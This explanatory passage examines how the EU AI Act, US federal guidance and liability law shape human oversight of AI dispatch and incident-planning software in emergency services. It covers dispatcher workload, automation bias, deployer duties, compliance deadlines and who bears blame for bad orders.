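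The Act doesn't require a person to approve each assignment. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use, so supervising the system can be enough. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two competent people must normally each verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for ambulances, so Sweden's automatic release for the most urgent calls seems compatible with Article 14, provided that dispatchers can correct it effectively.

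Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of proposals per person. A regulator could still argue that oversight isn't effective if one dispatcher has to judge 72 proposals an hour, especially given the evidence that time pressure weakens checking. Until regulators or courts settle the question, a service can't be sure how much attention the law requires.

The duty on automation bias is limited, because the provider only has to enable people to stay aware of the problem. Awareness didn't stop Skitka's students from following a faulty aid. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. It is much easier for a regulator to check that a warning appears in the manual than to check that a busy dispatcher has it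 in mind.

### What the service itself must do

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. London's design in effect made a call taker the overseer. That would probably not satisfy this rule unless the service also gave the call taker the information and training to refuse a bad choice.

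The service has other duties that bear on earlier failures:

- **Data:** as far as it controls the data going into the system, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
- **Monitoring:** if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately.
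- **Records:** it must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
- **Openness:** it must tell affected workers before using the system at work, and tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

The duty to suspend a dangerous system gives services a reason to practise allocating crews by hand, but Article 26 doesn't require such practice. If a service had too few staff to allocate crews by hand, its managers would have to choose between leaving a suspect system running and making callers wait.

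Article 14 also allows a provider to rely partly on oversight measures that the service carries out. The provider's instructions could require a dispatcher to verify every recommendation. The service would then be legally required to follow them, even though the Act itself doesn't require a dispatcher to approve each recommendation. Before signing the contract, a service should work out how many dispatchers these checks would take in its busiest hour.

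Public bodies and private companies providing public services must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment must describe how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if the risks occur. Organisations can use the assessment to record who can stop the system and how the service will work without it.

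*How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, published by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), presents the law as a framework for keeping control of AI rather than a set of rigid rules. That description is fair, so two neighbouring services could both comply while giving their dispatchers very different amounts of control.

### Deadlines that run to 2030

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Triage software that is high-risk because it is a medical device has until 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published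 only one of the planned standards, on quality management.

Systems already on the market when the rules start have even longer to comply. The rules apply to them only after a significant change in their design, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. A city could therefore install an existing dispatch product in 2028 and run it unchanged for two years before it had to meet these requirements. Software intended only for private ambulance companies has no final deadline, so an old design could stay outside the rules indefinitely.

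### American rules stop at the federal government

In the United States, the closest federal equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. AI used for safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, including emergency services, is presumed to be high-impact. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would increase the overall risk.

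The memorandum binds federal agencies, so it could apply to planning software at FEMA or the Coast Guard, but not at a city fire department or county 911 centre. CISA's description of AI as a decision-support tool is advice, which a local centre may ignore.

Seattle's fire department introduced AI prompts without telling callers. A service in Europe couldn't do the same once the European rules take effect, but Article 26 doesn't explain how to inform people while they are reporting a collapse. A recorded message would delay the call by seconds, and almost nobody about to call would see a notice on a website.

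### Who answers for a bad order

Suppose planning software recommends sending a crew to the west wall, the commander agrees, and the wall falls. The AI Act places duties on the company and the service but has no separate rule for blaming or excusing the commander. Discipline and most claims for compensation depend on other law. For software that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive is also meant to let injured people claim against the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. Many such claims could fail, because a recommendation can turn out badly even when the software isn't defective.

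Article 14 gives the commander the ability to override the software, but it doesn't guarantee the commander protection if someone then dies on the side that the crew left. Anyone reading the log will see that the commander went against the software's recommendation, and the override may look reckless even if it was sensible at the time.

Commanders may follow advice they distrust if they expect more blame for overriding the software than for following it. In a hypothetical case, a commander thinks serious harm to the crew is 60% likely if they follow the software and 40% likely if they override it. If harm occurs, the commander expects certain blame after an override but only a 25% chance of blame after following the software. The overall chance of blame is then 15% for following and 40% for overriding, so the commander has a career incentive to choose the option they think is more dangerous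 for the crew. A service could remove this incentive by judging both choices on what the commander knew and had time to check.

There are still good reasons to name a responsible person. Someone who expects to explain an order has more reason to examine it, and an inquiry can ask that person why one life was prioritised over another. A written delegation of authority already makes clear who commands an incident. If responsibility were spread across a supplier, a control room and a council, each might refer a bereaved family to the next.

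Critics object that a name on the order can conceal who had control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the named person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they could barely influence. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning from a specialist, Walter: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." A dispatcher with 39 seconds for each proposal may formally approve all 72 in an hour, but the manager who chose to employ one reviewer had more influence over how many mistakes got through.

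London's official inquiry supports the objection, because it found that managers had rushed the project. Punishing the call takers for accepting the computer's proposals, as the design required, would not have fixed the bad data, the missing paper or the separated control room. The lawsuit over Pamela Hogan's death in Seattle offers less guidance, because the ambulance contractor settled and the events predate the AI prompts.

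The objection therefore seems right about operators who only click to approve, but it is a reason to hold people responsible for the decisions they controlled, not to hold nobody responsible. The commander should answer for ignoring a crew's warning about the wall, the manager for the number of reviewers, and whoever set the weight on a rescuer's life for that choice. Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), proposing that agencies justify using an algorithm and submit the decision to use it to democratic review, instead of relying on an individual to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

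An investigator can assign responsibility this way only if the emergency service records the conditions under which a person approved an order. A log of recommendations and clicks shows who approved it, but not whether that person could have recognized it was a mistake. The service would also need to record what was on the screen, how many other decisions were waiting and whether the person had any practical way to refuse.
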